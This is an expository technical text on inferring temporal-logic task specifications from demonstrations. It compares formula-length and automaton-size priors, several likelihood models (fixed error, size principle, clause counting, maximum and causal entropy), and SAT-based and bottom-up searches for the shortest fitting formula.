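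When a solution consists of several DFAs, "smallest" can be defined in more than one way. Lauffer and colleagues treat two DFAs with three states each as neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four states, so they keep both solutions. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) instead prefers the solution with the fewest states in total. Reaching n goals then takes 2n states if any order is allowed and n + 1 if the order is fixed. Minimising the total therefore favours a fixed order again, but the gap now grows linearly with n instead of exponentially.

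### Where length favours the plain goal

Formula length and automaton size both favour a simple goal over a task that adds an earlier step. Suppose an agent picks up a key and then reaches a goal tile. "Reach the goal" is F g, which has two nodes and two DFA states. "Get the key, then reach the goal" is F(k ∧ F g), which has five nodes and three states. The formula-length prior favours the plain goal by eight to one at λ = ln 2 and by about 8,100 to one at λ = 3. Lauffer and colleagues' DFA code favours it by about 510 to one.

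If the episode ends at the goal, the formula F g ("eventually g") describes a state-based task. Because F g is short, the length prior favours the state-based task here. Each further step in a sequence adds three nodes to the formula and one state to its automaton.

State-based tasks can still have long formulas. Suppose a table is set when the plate, fork, knife and cup are all in place at once. The task F(plate ∧ fork ∧ knife ∧ cup) depends only on the state reached, but its formula has eight nodes, three more than F(a ∧ F b). Its automaton has two states, one fewer than that of F(a ∧ F b). Counting nodes therefore penalises a detailed description of the goal even when the task needs little memory, which is what counting automaton states penalises.

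### How a new operator changes the ranking

A designer can make almost any kind of task short by adding an operator for it. For example, a B b ("a before b") could stand for F(a ∧ F b). The ordered task would then have three nodes while "visit both" still has five, so at λ = 3 the prior, previously neutral between them, would favour the ordered task by about 400 to one. With n goals, the operator shortens the ordered formula from 3n − 1 nodes to 2n − 1. An operator for "visit both" would shift the prior towards that task instead.

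Standard operators can do the same. The rule "no visit to b before a", which doesn't require a visit to either, can be written in three ways:

| Available operators | Formula | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| U and G | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b | 8 |
| H ("historically") and P ("once") | H(b → P a) | 5 |
| W ("weak until") | ¬b W a | 4 |

"Visit both" has five nodes whether it is written with F or P, so the ordering rule can be longer, shorter or the same length, depending on which operators it uses.

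The "since" operator (S) shortens the formulas for some tasks that require memory. If the robot must dry off (brown) and then stay out of the water (blue) for the rest of the run, the formula is ¬blue S brown, which has four nodes. Written with future operators, the same task is F(brown ∧ ¬X F blue), which has seven.

No set of operators gives the shortest formula for every task. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that past and future temporal logics can each be exponentially more succinct than the other on some properties.

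Removing operators can make a task impossible to express. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that temporal logic without "since" and "until" is strictly less expressive. This smaller logic cannot express the rule about water, because "eventually" and "once" can express that a brown tile comes later or came earlier, but not that one comes between every blue tile and the next yellow one. A prior over the smaller logic therefore gives the rule probability zero.

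The choice of propositions also affects formula length. If the designer supplies the proposition "wet", the rule about water becomes G ¬(wet ∧ yellow), with 5 nodes instead of 11. The memory is then in the state and the labelling function instead of the formula, so the length prior doesn't penalise it.

### Why the invariance theorem offers little comfort

The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how much the choice of general-purpose programming language can affect description length. For any two such languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given sequence of data differ by at most a constant c, which doesn't depend on the data. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other, and c is roughly the length of that interpreter.

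The theorem also applies to programs that describe tasks, but c can be large. If a change of language lengthens one task's description by c bits and shortens another's by c bits, the difference between their lengths changes by 2c bits. With c = 100 and a prior that halves with every bit, the prior odds can change by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. If each demonstration favours the right task by two to one, offsetting that change takes 200 demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used one or two demonstrations in their 2021 experiments. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* also warns that, with small samples, the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

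Formulas and DFAs also fall outside the theorem, because neither is a general-purpose programming language. For the task of reaching n goals in any order, the formula has 3n − 1 nodes and the DFA has 2ⁿ states, so no constant bounds the difference in size.

The choice of measure therefore needs its own justification, which is often convenience. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, count distinct subformulas because this suits their proofs by induction, not because agents' tasks tend to be short by that count.

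### When no reward on states can express the task

A reward on current states cannot explain every behaviour, so an observer may need to infer an order. For example, suppose a robot starts on a tile s between tiles a and b, and each episode lasts four moves. The run s, a, s, b, s completes "visit a, then b", but the run s, b, s, a, s does not. Both runs contain the same states and moves equally often, so any reward on states or moves gives them the same undiscounted total. The task is therefore history-dependent.

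"Visit both" is also history-dependent. The runs (s, a, s, a, s) and (s, b, s, b, s) both fail, and together they contain the same states and moves as two copies of the successful run (s, a, s, b, s). If the two failed runs have the same total reward, the successful run must have that total too.

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward. Their proof covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories.

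One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that use the same action in both states are also optimal, although the task forbids them. Similarly, a reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because if it makes "always up" and "always left" equally good, it can't make every mixture of the two worse.

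An observer who knows the environment can test whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compute how often each one visits each state, and do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. They then use a linear program to find a reward that gives all acceptable policies the same value and the others a lower one, or to show that no such reward exists. This takes polynomial time. However, the task must be given as a list of policies or trajectories, and this list can be exponentially long even when the observer's formula is short.

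They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, at least some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also arise outside contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks that agents have in practice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies classes of task that people care about, such as those with several objectives or limits on risk, and derives the exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express them.

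### Adding the automaton's memory to the state

A state-based explanation does become available for any task with a DFA, if the observer adds the DFA's memory to the state. The construction is the synchronous product of the environment and the automaton. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, define a version for machines that can also read the whole trajectory. For an ordinary DFA, it works as follows:

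1. Each product state is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the environment and q is a memory state of the DFA.
2. When the agent acts, the environment moves from s to s′ with its usual probability.
3. The DFA reads the propositions true in s′ and moves from q to the one memory state q′ that its rules allow.
4. When the episode ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the DFA is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

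Every successful run earns 1 and every other run earns 0, so the task is state-based in the product.

This works for any regular task, meaning one that a DFA can recognise, but it multiplies the number of states. The Office world, a small gridworld from research on reward machines, has 108 reachable states in Roy and Huang's version. Four goals in a fixed order give a product with up to 540 states, and four goals in any order give up to 1,728. The DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so even a small environment and a short formula can give a very large product.

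An observer who doesn't know which automaton to add could store the entire history instead, but with four actions there are over a billion possible 15-step sequences.

Even when a reward machine has the right memory, someone must still choose its rewards. Zhou and Li built one by hand for a task in which an agent finds a key, unlocks a door, drops the key and picks up an object. With one plausible set of rewards for the steps, agents made no progress in five million interactions. The same rewards worked better once the machine also counted events such as door openings.

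### A reward that failed when one tile disappeared

A state-based reward can also fit the demonstrations in one environment and fail in a slightly different one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show this in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* with the simpler task "reach yellow, avoid red", after removing the water tiles and the drying tiles. They used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit the demonstrations with a reward that depended on whether the robot was on a red tile, on a yellow tile, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava (red) and reached a charger (yellow).

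They then removed one charging tile without changing the reward or the discount factor. The path with the highest discounted reward now went through the lava.

Discounting explains how this can happen. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step on a charger and stays there once it arrives. Arriving at step 3 is worth about 1.06, and arriving at step 7 about 0.24. If the shorter route crosses lava at step 2, the robot will take it unless the penalty for lava is greater than about 1.7. A smaller penalty can fit demonstrations in which a charger is close by and the safe route is short, but fail to keep the robot off lava when the only remaining charger requires a long detour.

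The failure comes from the learned reward values, which encode a trade-off between lava and delay that happened to give the right behaviour on the original grid. The order of events is not the cause, since a reward on current states can express this task if the episode ends at yellow or red. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a different discount factor could fix the behaviour, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose that factor.

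Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will act may therefore be unable to write one reward for the task. The formula F yellow ∧ G ¬red rules out the path through the lava on both grids, however long the detour is.

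## How demonstrations count against a shorter formula

A length prior gives F g a higher probability than F(k ∧ F g). Demonstrations can reverse this order only if they are more probable under the longer formula, and how much more probable they are depends on the likelihood model. Under the simplest model, a longer and stricter formula can never become more probable than a shorter one, but under another, three demonstrations can outweigh the prior's penalty for six extra clauses.

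### A fixed error rate

The simplest model gives a demonstration a likelihood of 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε if it doesn't, where ε is a small error rate. Shah and colleagues tested this model as one of two likelihoods. With ε = 0.1, a demonstration that satisfies only one of two formulas multiplies the odds in favor of that formula by nine, while one that satisfies both leaves the odds unchanged.

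Suppose the likelihood rewards a formula only for the demonstrations that satisfy it. Every trace that satisfies F(k ∧ F g) also satisfies F g, so no demonstration can favour the longer formula. A run in which the agent reaches the goal without the key counts against the longer formula, and every other run is neutral. A longer formula gains only if it accepts demonstrations that the shorter one rejects, as F a ∨ F b does compared with F a when the agent sometimes reaches only b. Because every trace satisfies the formula *true*, adding a prior for short formulas makes it the MAP specification. A search for the shortest formula consistent with positive examples alone gives the same result.

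Shah and colleagues avoid that outcome because their prior makes extra clauses more probable, but the demonstrations still contribute little. In their scenario with nine candidate clauses, if every demonstration satisfies all nine, all 512 subsets of the clauses fit equally well, and the full set keeps its prior probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%, after any number of demonstrations. In their experiment, adding demonstrations did not reduce the number of different formulas in the posterior, and simple, uninformative formulas kept much of the probability.

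Methods for labelled traces usually look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction of the traces, instead of giving each error a probability. Fahim and colleagues also allow for errors in the recording. They consider every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k truth values, and require the formula to classify at least one of these correctly. For a trace with two steps and two propositions, k = 1 gives five versions, including the original. Both kinds of tolerance make short formulas easier to fit, and neither favours a formula for being stricter.

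### The size principle

A stricter task leaves the agent fewer ways to succeed, so each one should be more probable. Suppose 50 possible traces satisfy F g, 10 of them also satisfy F(k ∧ F g), and a successful agent is equally likely to produce any trace that satisfies its task. A trace in which the agent picks up the key and then reaches the goal has probability 1/50 under the short formula and 1/10 under the long one. Each demonstration of this kind favours the long formula by five to one, so three favour it by 125 to one.

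This is the size principle. Of two hypotheses that fit the data, the more restrictive one has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The principle comes from research on how people learn concepts from a few examples. Tenenbaum argues in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that inferring a rule and judging by similarity to known examples are both special cases of Bayesian learning.

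The principle holds only if the true task influenced which traces the observer sees. If someone picks traces without regard to the task and a teacher labels them, a trace that satisfies both formulas gets a positive label whichever formula is the true task, so the label favours neither. A demonstration is therefore stronger evidence for a strict task than the same trace with a positive label.

### Counting clauses

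The second likelihood of Shah and colleagues applies the size principle without using the environment. A formula with N clauses divides traces into 2^N groups, according to which clauses are true. They assume that an agent that has not been given the task is equally likely to produce a trace from any group. Only one group satisfies the whole formula, so they make the likelihood of a satisfying demonstration proportional to 2^N. Adding a clause that the demonstration also satisfies therefore doubles the demonstration's likelihood.

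In the scenario with nine clauses, five satisfying demonstrations raise the odds for each clause from 4:1 to 128:1. The probability of the full set rises from 13% to 93%. In the experiment, clause counting recovered the complete specification better than the fixed error rate did, and the posterior narrowed to fewer formulas with more demonstrations.

The doubling can overcome a strong prior quickly. Under the forest prior, the odds against a complete order of four subtasks are 63,000 to one. A complete order has six clauses, so each demonstration that follows it multiplies the odds in its favour by 64, and three demonstrations outweigh the prior. But a factor of 64 is too high, because four subtasks have only 24 possible orders, and an agent that chose one at random would follow a given order with probability 1/24. With a factor of 24, outweighing the prior takes four demonstrations.

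Redundant clauses cause a similar error by making the evidence depend on how the formula is written. In a complete order of four subtasks, the eventual clauses for the first three are redundant. Including them doesn't change which traces the formula accepts, but it multiplies the likelihood by 8 for every demonstration, or by about 33,000 after five.

Failed demonstrations need a separate rule. Shah and colleagues say they set ε so that one failed demonstration cancels four successful ones. (The printed ε is greater than 1, so it is presumably a negative logarithm.) They also recorded people setting a dinner table 71 times. With the forest prior, the most probable formula contained "fork before spoon", a clause that the true task lacks and that four demonstrations violated. The other 67 each doubled the formula's likelihood, but under the stated rule the four failures should easily have outweighed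 them. Either the program penalised failures less than intended, or its random search missed the better formula.

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) warn that learning from demonstrations alone can over-constrain a task. They use the same likelihood but let a teacher label some traces as unacceptable. If two formulas both reject such a trace, the label favors the one with fewer clauses, by at most two to one, because there are fewer ways to violate it. A negative label is strong evidence only against a formula that accepts the trace.

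### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Counting clauses ignores how hard each clause is to satisfy. Avoiding a distant lava tile takes no effort, while reaching a distant charger rarely happens by accident. In their 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive a likelihood that takes this into account. They assume that the agent achieves its task with a certain success rate s and is otherwise as random as possible. The principle of maximum entropy then gives

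P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · e^β / Z if the trace ξ satisfies φ, and w(ξ) / Z if it doesn't.

The weight w(ξ) is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the trace. The number β measures how strongly the agent favours success, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Neither β nor Z needs to be computed. Let W₁ be the total weight of all traces that satisfy φ, and W₀ the total weight of all others. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the satisfying traces must have total probability s, so

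Z = e^β · W₁ + W₀ and s = e^β · W₁ / Z.

It follows that e^β / Z = s / W₁ and 1 / Z = (1 − s) / W₀. If every state offers the same number of actions, uniformly random actions produce the trace ξ with probability P₀(ξ) = w(ξ) / (W₁ + W₀). They satisfy φ with probability r = W₁ / (W₁ + W₀), the random-satisfaction rate. Substituting these gives the closed form:

- P(ξ | φ) = P₀(ξ) · s / r if ξ satisfies φ;
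- P(ξ | φ) = P₀(ξ) · (1 − s) / (1 − r) if it doesn't.

The factor P₀(ξ) is the same for every candidate formula, so it cancels when formulas are compared. The rest of a formula's likelihood depends only on how many demonstrations satisfy it, the agent's success rate s, and the rate r at which random actions would satisfy it. At s = 0.9 and r = 0.1, each demonstration that satisfies the formula multiplies its likelihood by 9 relative to random behaviour, and each one that doesn't divides it by 9. If r is 0.01 instead, a satisfying demonstration multiplies the likelihood by 90, while one that doesn't satisfy the formula still divides it by only about 10.

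Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate s as the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula. With n demonstrations, the log-likelihood relative to random behaviour is then n times

s · ln(s / r) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s) / (1 − r)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between success rates of s and r, a measure of how different they are. A formula and its negation get the same value, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude any formula that the agent satisfies less often than random actions would.

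### Why a flat prior leads to overfitting

The 2017 paper uses a flat prior, which makes all remaining candidates equally probable. If several formulas accept the same demonstrations, they have the same estimated s, and the one with the lowest r has the highest posterior probability. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove this for any chain of specifications in which each accepts every trace the previous one accepts. Adding traces to a specification can only raise r, and the divergence falls as r rises towards s. The most restrictive specification in the chain that accepts the given demonstrations therefore always has the highest posterior probability.

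In the gridworld, the method recovered exactly the rule about water from five demonstrations and 930 candidate formulas. But the candidates came from a small grammar that allowed at most one implication inside a single "historically" or "once", and this limit on complexity took the place of a length prior.

Without such a limit, the most restrictive specification accepts only the demonstrations. Suppose an agent makes 15 moves on a deterministic grid, with four actions in each state. Random actions reproduce its exact route with probability 4⁻¹⁵, about one in a billion. If the task is "follow exactly this route" and the agent always succeeds, the demonstration has a likelihood of 1, the maximum. But that specification gives no guidance if the agent starts from another tile.

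A length prior prevents this because a formula that lists routes is long. With a proposition for each tile, the formula X(t₁ ∧ X(t₂ ∧ …)) for a 15-move route has 44 nodes, while F g has 2. At λ = ln 8, each extra node divides the prior by 8, so the prior odds against the route formula are 2¹²⁶ to one. If random actions reach g half the time, one demonstration favours the route formula by only 2²⁹ to one. Each demonstration that follows a new route adds another 45 nodes to the formula, which divides its prior by 2¹³⁵ and improves its likelihood relative to F g by a factor of at most 2²⁹.

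After five identical demonstrations, the longer formula "follow exactly this route" is more probable than F g, even with the length prior. Repetition is strong evidence for the longer formula under the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that an agent with the task F g would choose at random among all successful traces. But a robot that always plans the same shortest path would also repeat itself, even if following that route were not its task.

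In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) say that good priors are essential for avoiding overfitting and for making one or two demonstrations enough. They leave open how to set these priors.

A significance test can also limit how much an observer reads into the data. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, infer rules about packed boxes, such as "all cans are east of the oranges". They move the objects to random positions to estimate how often each clause would hold by accident. They keep a clause only if the probability that it would hold by accident in every demonstration is below 0.05. A clause that holds in half of all random arrangements needs five demonstrations to pass, and one that holds in 90% needs 29. Clause length matters only because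 they cap it and skip clauses already implied by shorter ones. They also test each clause separately, so if the demonstrator intended none of 100 candidate clauses, up to five can be expected to pass by chance.

### How many demonstrations a longer formula needs

With a length prior and the maximum-entropy likelihood, the point at which a longer formula overtakes a shorter one has a simple expression. Suppose the longer formula has Δ more nodes, every one of n demonstrations satisfies both formulas, and the success rate is 1 under both. Each demonstration then has likelihood P₀(ξ) / r, and the posterior odds in favour of the longer formula are

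e^(−λΔ) · (r_short / r_long)ⁿ.

These odds exceed 1 when

n > λΔ / ln(r_short / r_long).

The numerator is the prior's penalty on the extra nodes, and the denominator is the evidence from one demonstration. Doubling the number of extra nodes doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Only the ratio of the r values matters.

The formula F(k ∧ F g) has three more nodes than F g. At an invented rate of λ = ln 8, the prior odds against the longer formula are therefore 8³, or 512, to one.

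| Random rate of F g | Random rate of F(k ∧ F g) | Evidence per demonstration | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.11 to 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | no number suffices |

Four demonstrations are enough to outweigh the prior for the shorter formula if random action sequences that reach the goal rarely pick up the key first. The observer needs dozens if such sequences usually pick up the key first, for instance because it lies in the only corridor. If they always do, the demonstrations can't distinguish the two formulas, and the observer must rely on the prior alone.

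A demonstration that fails the long formula raises the number of satisfying demonstrations needed to support it. Suppose the success rate is 0.9 under both formulas, the random rates are 0.5 for the short formula and 0.1 for the long one, and in one run the agent reaches the goal without the key. That run favours the short formula by 16 to one, so the long formula now needs six satisfying demonstrations instead of four. If the success rate were 1, the same run would permanently rule out the long formula.

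Episode length also matters. On a small grid, an agent that acts randomly for long enough will almost certainly pick up the key and later reach the goal. If its success rates on the two formulas rise to 0.99 and 0.95, the long formula needs 152 demonstrations, even if the demonstrating agent walks straight to the key every time, because the closed form depends only on whether a trace satisfies the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe an extension in which every step has some chance of ending the episode, so that delay lowers the chance of success.

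### When outcomes are random

The maximum-entropy likelihood has a flaw when actions can have random results. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that weighting traces only by the exponential of their reward is correct if each action has a single possible result. Random dynamics require the additional factor w(ξ), and even then the model assigns too much probability to lucky outcomes.

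Suppose a robot has one move left. The action "go" reaches the charger with probability 1/2, and "stay" never does. At β = 3, the trace in which "go" succeeds has weight ½ · e³, about 10, and the trace in which it fails has weight ½. The model therefore predicts that "go" succeeds 95% of the time, even though the true probability is 1/2 and the robot can't change it.

Maximum causal entropy removes this error. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains the word "causal": each action depends only on the states so far, and not on future ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia apply the principle to specifications. Working backwards from the end of the episode, they compute two values for each partial trace ξ:

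- At the end, V(ξ) = β if ξ satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise.
- For an action a, Q(ξ, a) is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their true probabilities.
- Before the end, V(ξ) = ln Σ e^Q(ξ, a), where the sum runs over all available actions.

The agent then takes action a with probability e^(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ)). In the example, Q is 1.5 for "go" and 0 for "stay", so the robot chooses "go" with probability 0.82, though "go" still succeeds only half the time. If no outcome is random, this model is identical to the maximum-entropy model.

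The two models differ most on failed demonstrations. In the closed form, every failure multiplies a formula's likelihood by (1 − s) / (1 − r), whatever the agent did before it failed. This factor is below 1 whenever the agent does better than random, and it is lowest for the formula with the lowest r, so a failure counts most against the strictest task. The causal model instead scores each action by how it changes the chances of success, so an agent that heads for the charger and slips still provides evidence that it was trying to reach it.

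Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the models on a single 15-step run, with a slip probability of 1/32 and an assumed success rate of 0.9. The agent tried to recharge without touching lava but failed. The older model ranked the agent's actual task as the least likely candidate, below even the formula *true*, which corresponds to random behaviour. The causal model made the actual task more than three times as likely as any other candidate.

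They also scored eight candidate formulas on six demonstrations of the full recharging task, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping. The table adds each formula's node count and the effect of a length prior with λ = ln 8.

| Candidate | Nodes | Log-likelihood relative to *true* | After subtracting λ · size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *true* | 1 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Recharge | 2 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Avoid lava | 3 | −22 | −28.2 |
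| Recharge, avoid lava | 6 | 4 | −8.5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 11 | −10 | −32.9 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 14 | 15 | −14.1 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 15 | −2 | −33.2 |
| All three (the true task) | 18 | 27 | −10.4 |

With a flat prior, the true task is clearly the most probable. With the length prior, "recharge" is about 80,000 times as probable as the true task, because its formula has 16 fewer nodes. The six demonstrations contain evidence for the rule about water, but not enough to outweigh the prior at this λ. If further demonstrations provided the same evidence on average, it would take ten in total to make the true task more probable than "recharge".

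The figures also show that a stricter formula doesn't always have a higher causal likelihood. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the log-likelihood from 5 to 4, and "avoid lava" by itself has a far lower likelihood than *true*. An agent whose only task was to avoid lava would probably stay away from it rather than head for a charger. The theorem about the most restrictive specification therefore doesn't carry over to the causal model. Overfitting remains possible, though, because "follow exactly this route" still has a likelihood of 1 on a deterministic grid.

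### How rational the agent is

The number β is often called the agent's rationality. At β = 0, the agent acts at random regardless of its task, so every formula makes the demonstrations equally probable and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the agent succeeds more often, and its behaviour reveals more about the task.

An observer can fix either the success rate or β. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fix the success rate in their 2021 paper and use binary search to find the β that produces it for each formula. They suggest assuming a rate if there are only a few demonstrations and estimating it from the data if there are many. The size of the reward for success then doesn't matter, because if the observer doubles it, the search halves β and the policy stays the same.

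If the maximum-entropy likelihood uses the same success rate for two formulas, that rate cancels out of the comparison whenever a demonstration satisfies both. The illustration with rates of 0.5 and 0.1 therefore takes four demonstrations whether the agent succeeds 60% or 99% of the time.

Fixing β gives a different result. Each satisfying demonstration then favours the longer formula by a factor of

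(1 + (e^β − 1) · r_short) / (1 + (e^β − 1) · r_long).

| β | Success rate if the task is F g | Success rate if it is F(k ∧ F g) | Evidence per demonstration | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 1.04 to 1 | 153 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.59 to 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 3.62 to 1 | 5 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1 | 5 to 1 | 4 |

With a low β, an agent that needs the key would usually fail, so a run that includes the key is only slightly more probable under the longer formula. An observer who underestimates the agent's rationality will therefore tend to keep the shorter formula for too long. In the crossover formula, lowering β shrinks the denominator, which has the same effect as raising λ. Readers need both λ and β to know how strong the preference for short formulas is.

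### Violations instead of probabilities

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) measures how badly a trace violates a formula instead of how probable the trace is. If the formula is G p, a test for satisfaction can't distinguish a trace where p fails once from one where p fails at every step. The paper defines the violation cost as the smallest number of steps to remove so that the trace satisfies the formula, with later steps discounted.

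A formula fits well if the demonstrations have a much lower violation cost than random behaviour. Like r, this comparison prevents a trivial formula such as G *true* from scoring well, since random behaviour never violates it either.

Kasenberg and Scheutz give two versions of this score. The state-based version uses only the states that the agent visited. The action-based version assumes that the agent would repeat its observed actions in the same situations, and computes the expected violation cost of that policy. They compared the two in an environment with a good state and a bad state, where the action "try" reaches the good state with probability 0.01. The agent's task was G good. In three runs of ten steps, the agent always chose "try" but reached the good state only once.

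The state-based score was the same for G good and for G *false*, which no trace can satisfy, and 18 of 20 searches returned G *false* as the best formula. With the action-based score, G good was among the best formulas in all 20 searches. As with maximum causal entropy, the task could be inferred from the agent's choices even though the outcomes did not identify it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz have no posterior to report because the violation score is not a likelihood. They report every formula that no other formula from the same search beats on length or fit without doing worse on the other. The designer then decides how much better a formula must fit to justify an extra node. In their second test, a robot vacuum cleaner with a small battery had the task G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. Its three demonstrations were identical because the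 environment was deterministic.

No search recovered the true formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz count five nodes in it and three in G F roomClean, which also fits slightly better. All 20 searches returned both G F roomClean and the even shorter G roomClean, under either score. Kasenberg and Scheutz say these formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, because they are simpler and produce the same runs. They also point out that rewarding states in which the room is clean would have been enough.

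Whether the observer prefers G roomClean or G F roomClean can depend on the scale of the score. If the observer treated the negative score as a log-likelihood, adding the F would raise it by 8.2 under the state-based score and by 2.4 under the action-based score. With λ = 3, the same three demonstrations would therefore favour G F roomClean under the state-based score and G roomClean under the action-based one.

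## Finding the shortest formula that fits the examples

Many programs treat fit as pass or fail and return the shortest formula that passes, which is the limiting case of a length prior. If every demonstration picks up a key and then reaches the goal, these programs return F g rather than F(k ∧ F g), however many demonstrations there are. They do so even when each demonstration would be five times as likely under the longer formula in a maximum-entropy model. Only a trace that F g misclassifies can rule it out, so these programs depend on labelled traces, especially negative ones.

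### Translating the search into a satisfiability problem

Neider and Gavran find the shortest formula with a SAT solver, a program that either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a propositional formula or proves that there are none. For each number n of distinct subformulas, starting at 1, they write one large propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of that size fits the examples. On finite traces, the construction works as follows:

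1. **Structure.** Number the subformulas from 1 to n, with the whole formula as node n. One set of variables records which operator or proposition each node carries, and two more sets record its left and right child. Constraints give each node exactly one symbol, make node 1 a proposition, and require children to have lower numbers than their parents, which rules out loops.
2. **Meaning.** For each trace, node i and position t, a variable y(i, t) records whether the subformula at node i is true at position t. Constraints tie these variables to the symbols. For example, if node i carries X and its child is node j, then y(i, t) must equal y(j, t + 1), and y(i, t) must be false at the last position.
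3. **Labels.** The variable y(n, 0) must be true on every positive trace and false on every negative one.
4. **Search.** If the solver finds a solution, the program reads the temporal formula off the structure variables. If there is none, it raises n by one and starts again.

The search ends unless some trace is labeled both positive and negative, because a long enough formula can list the differences between the positive and negative traces. The program tries formula sizes in increasing order, so the first formula it finds is a shortest one.

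Suppose a robot should dry off before it recharges. The positive trace is white, brown, yellow, and the negative trace is white, yellow, brown. At n = 1 the only candidates are "brown" and "yellow", and both are false on the first tile of the positive trace. At n = 2 the solver can make node 1 "brown" and node 2 an X above it:

| Node | Positive trace, positions 0, 1, 2 | Negative trace, positions 0, 1, 2 |
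|---|---|---|
| 1: brown | false, true, false | false, false, true |
| 2: X (node 1) | true, false, false | false, true, false |

Node 2 is true at position 0 of the positive trace and false at position 0 of the negative one, so the answer is X brown, "the second tile is brown". This formula fits both traces but is not about the order of brown and yellow. More traces remove it, though the next answer isn't about order either:

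| Traces added | Shortest formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | X brown | 2 |
| Positive: white, white, brown, yellow. Negative: white, white, yellow, brown | F G yellow ("the last tile is yellow") | 3 |
| Also positive: white, brown, yellow, white | ¬yellow U brown, or F G ¬brown ("the last tile is not brown") | 4 |

The propositional formula grows with the cube of n and with the cube of each trace's length. In Neider and Gavran's tests, the solver often ran out of time when the traces totaled more than about 2,000 positions. They therefore also give a faster method, which finds formulas for many small subsets of the examples and joins them in a decision tree. With its default settings, this method finished all 192 test samples. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the exact search, although about 70% were the same size.

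### Why the shortest formula is hard to find

Finding a shortest formula that fits the examples is NP-hard, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) note in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* that the problem is NP-hard even for very small fragments of the logic. Deciding whether any formula of at most a given size fits is NP-complete.

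Finding the shortest formula is hard even when formulas can use only F and ∨. Suppose each positive trace starts on white and later visits a few coloured tiles, while the only negative trace stays on white. A formula that fits must name at least one colour from every positive trace. For example, F(blue ∨ brown) fits if every positive trace visits blue or brown. The shortest formula names the fewest colours that cover all the positive traces. Choosing those colours is the hitting set problem, a classic NP-complete problem.

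Programs can solve many practical instances of this problem, even though it is hard in the worst case. Because of that hardness, a program with a time limit may return a formula that isn't the shortest, or none.

### Building formulas from the bottom up

Instead of using a solver, a program can build formulas in order of size. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) starts from an algorithm of this kind by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger. That algorithm begins with the propositions and makes each larger formula by applying an operator to stored formulas. With each formula it stores a table of bits, one for every position of every trace. Computing a new table then takes only a few fast operations. For X, the program shifts each row by one place.

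The table also shows which formulas are redundant on the examples. If two formulas have the same table, replacing one with the other inside a larger formula never changes whether the larger formula fits, so the program keeps only one.

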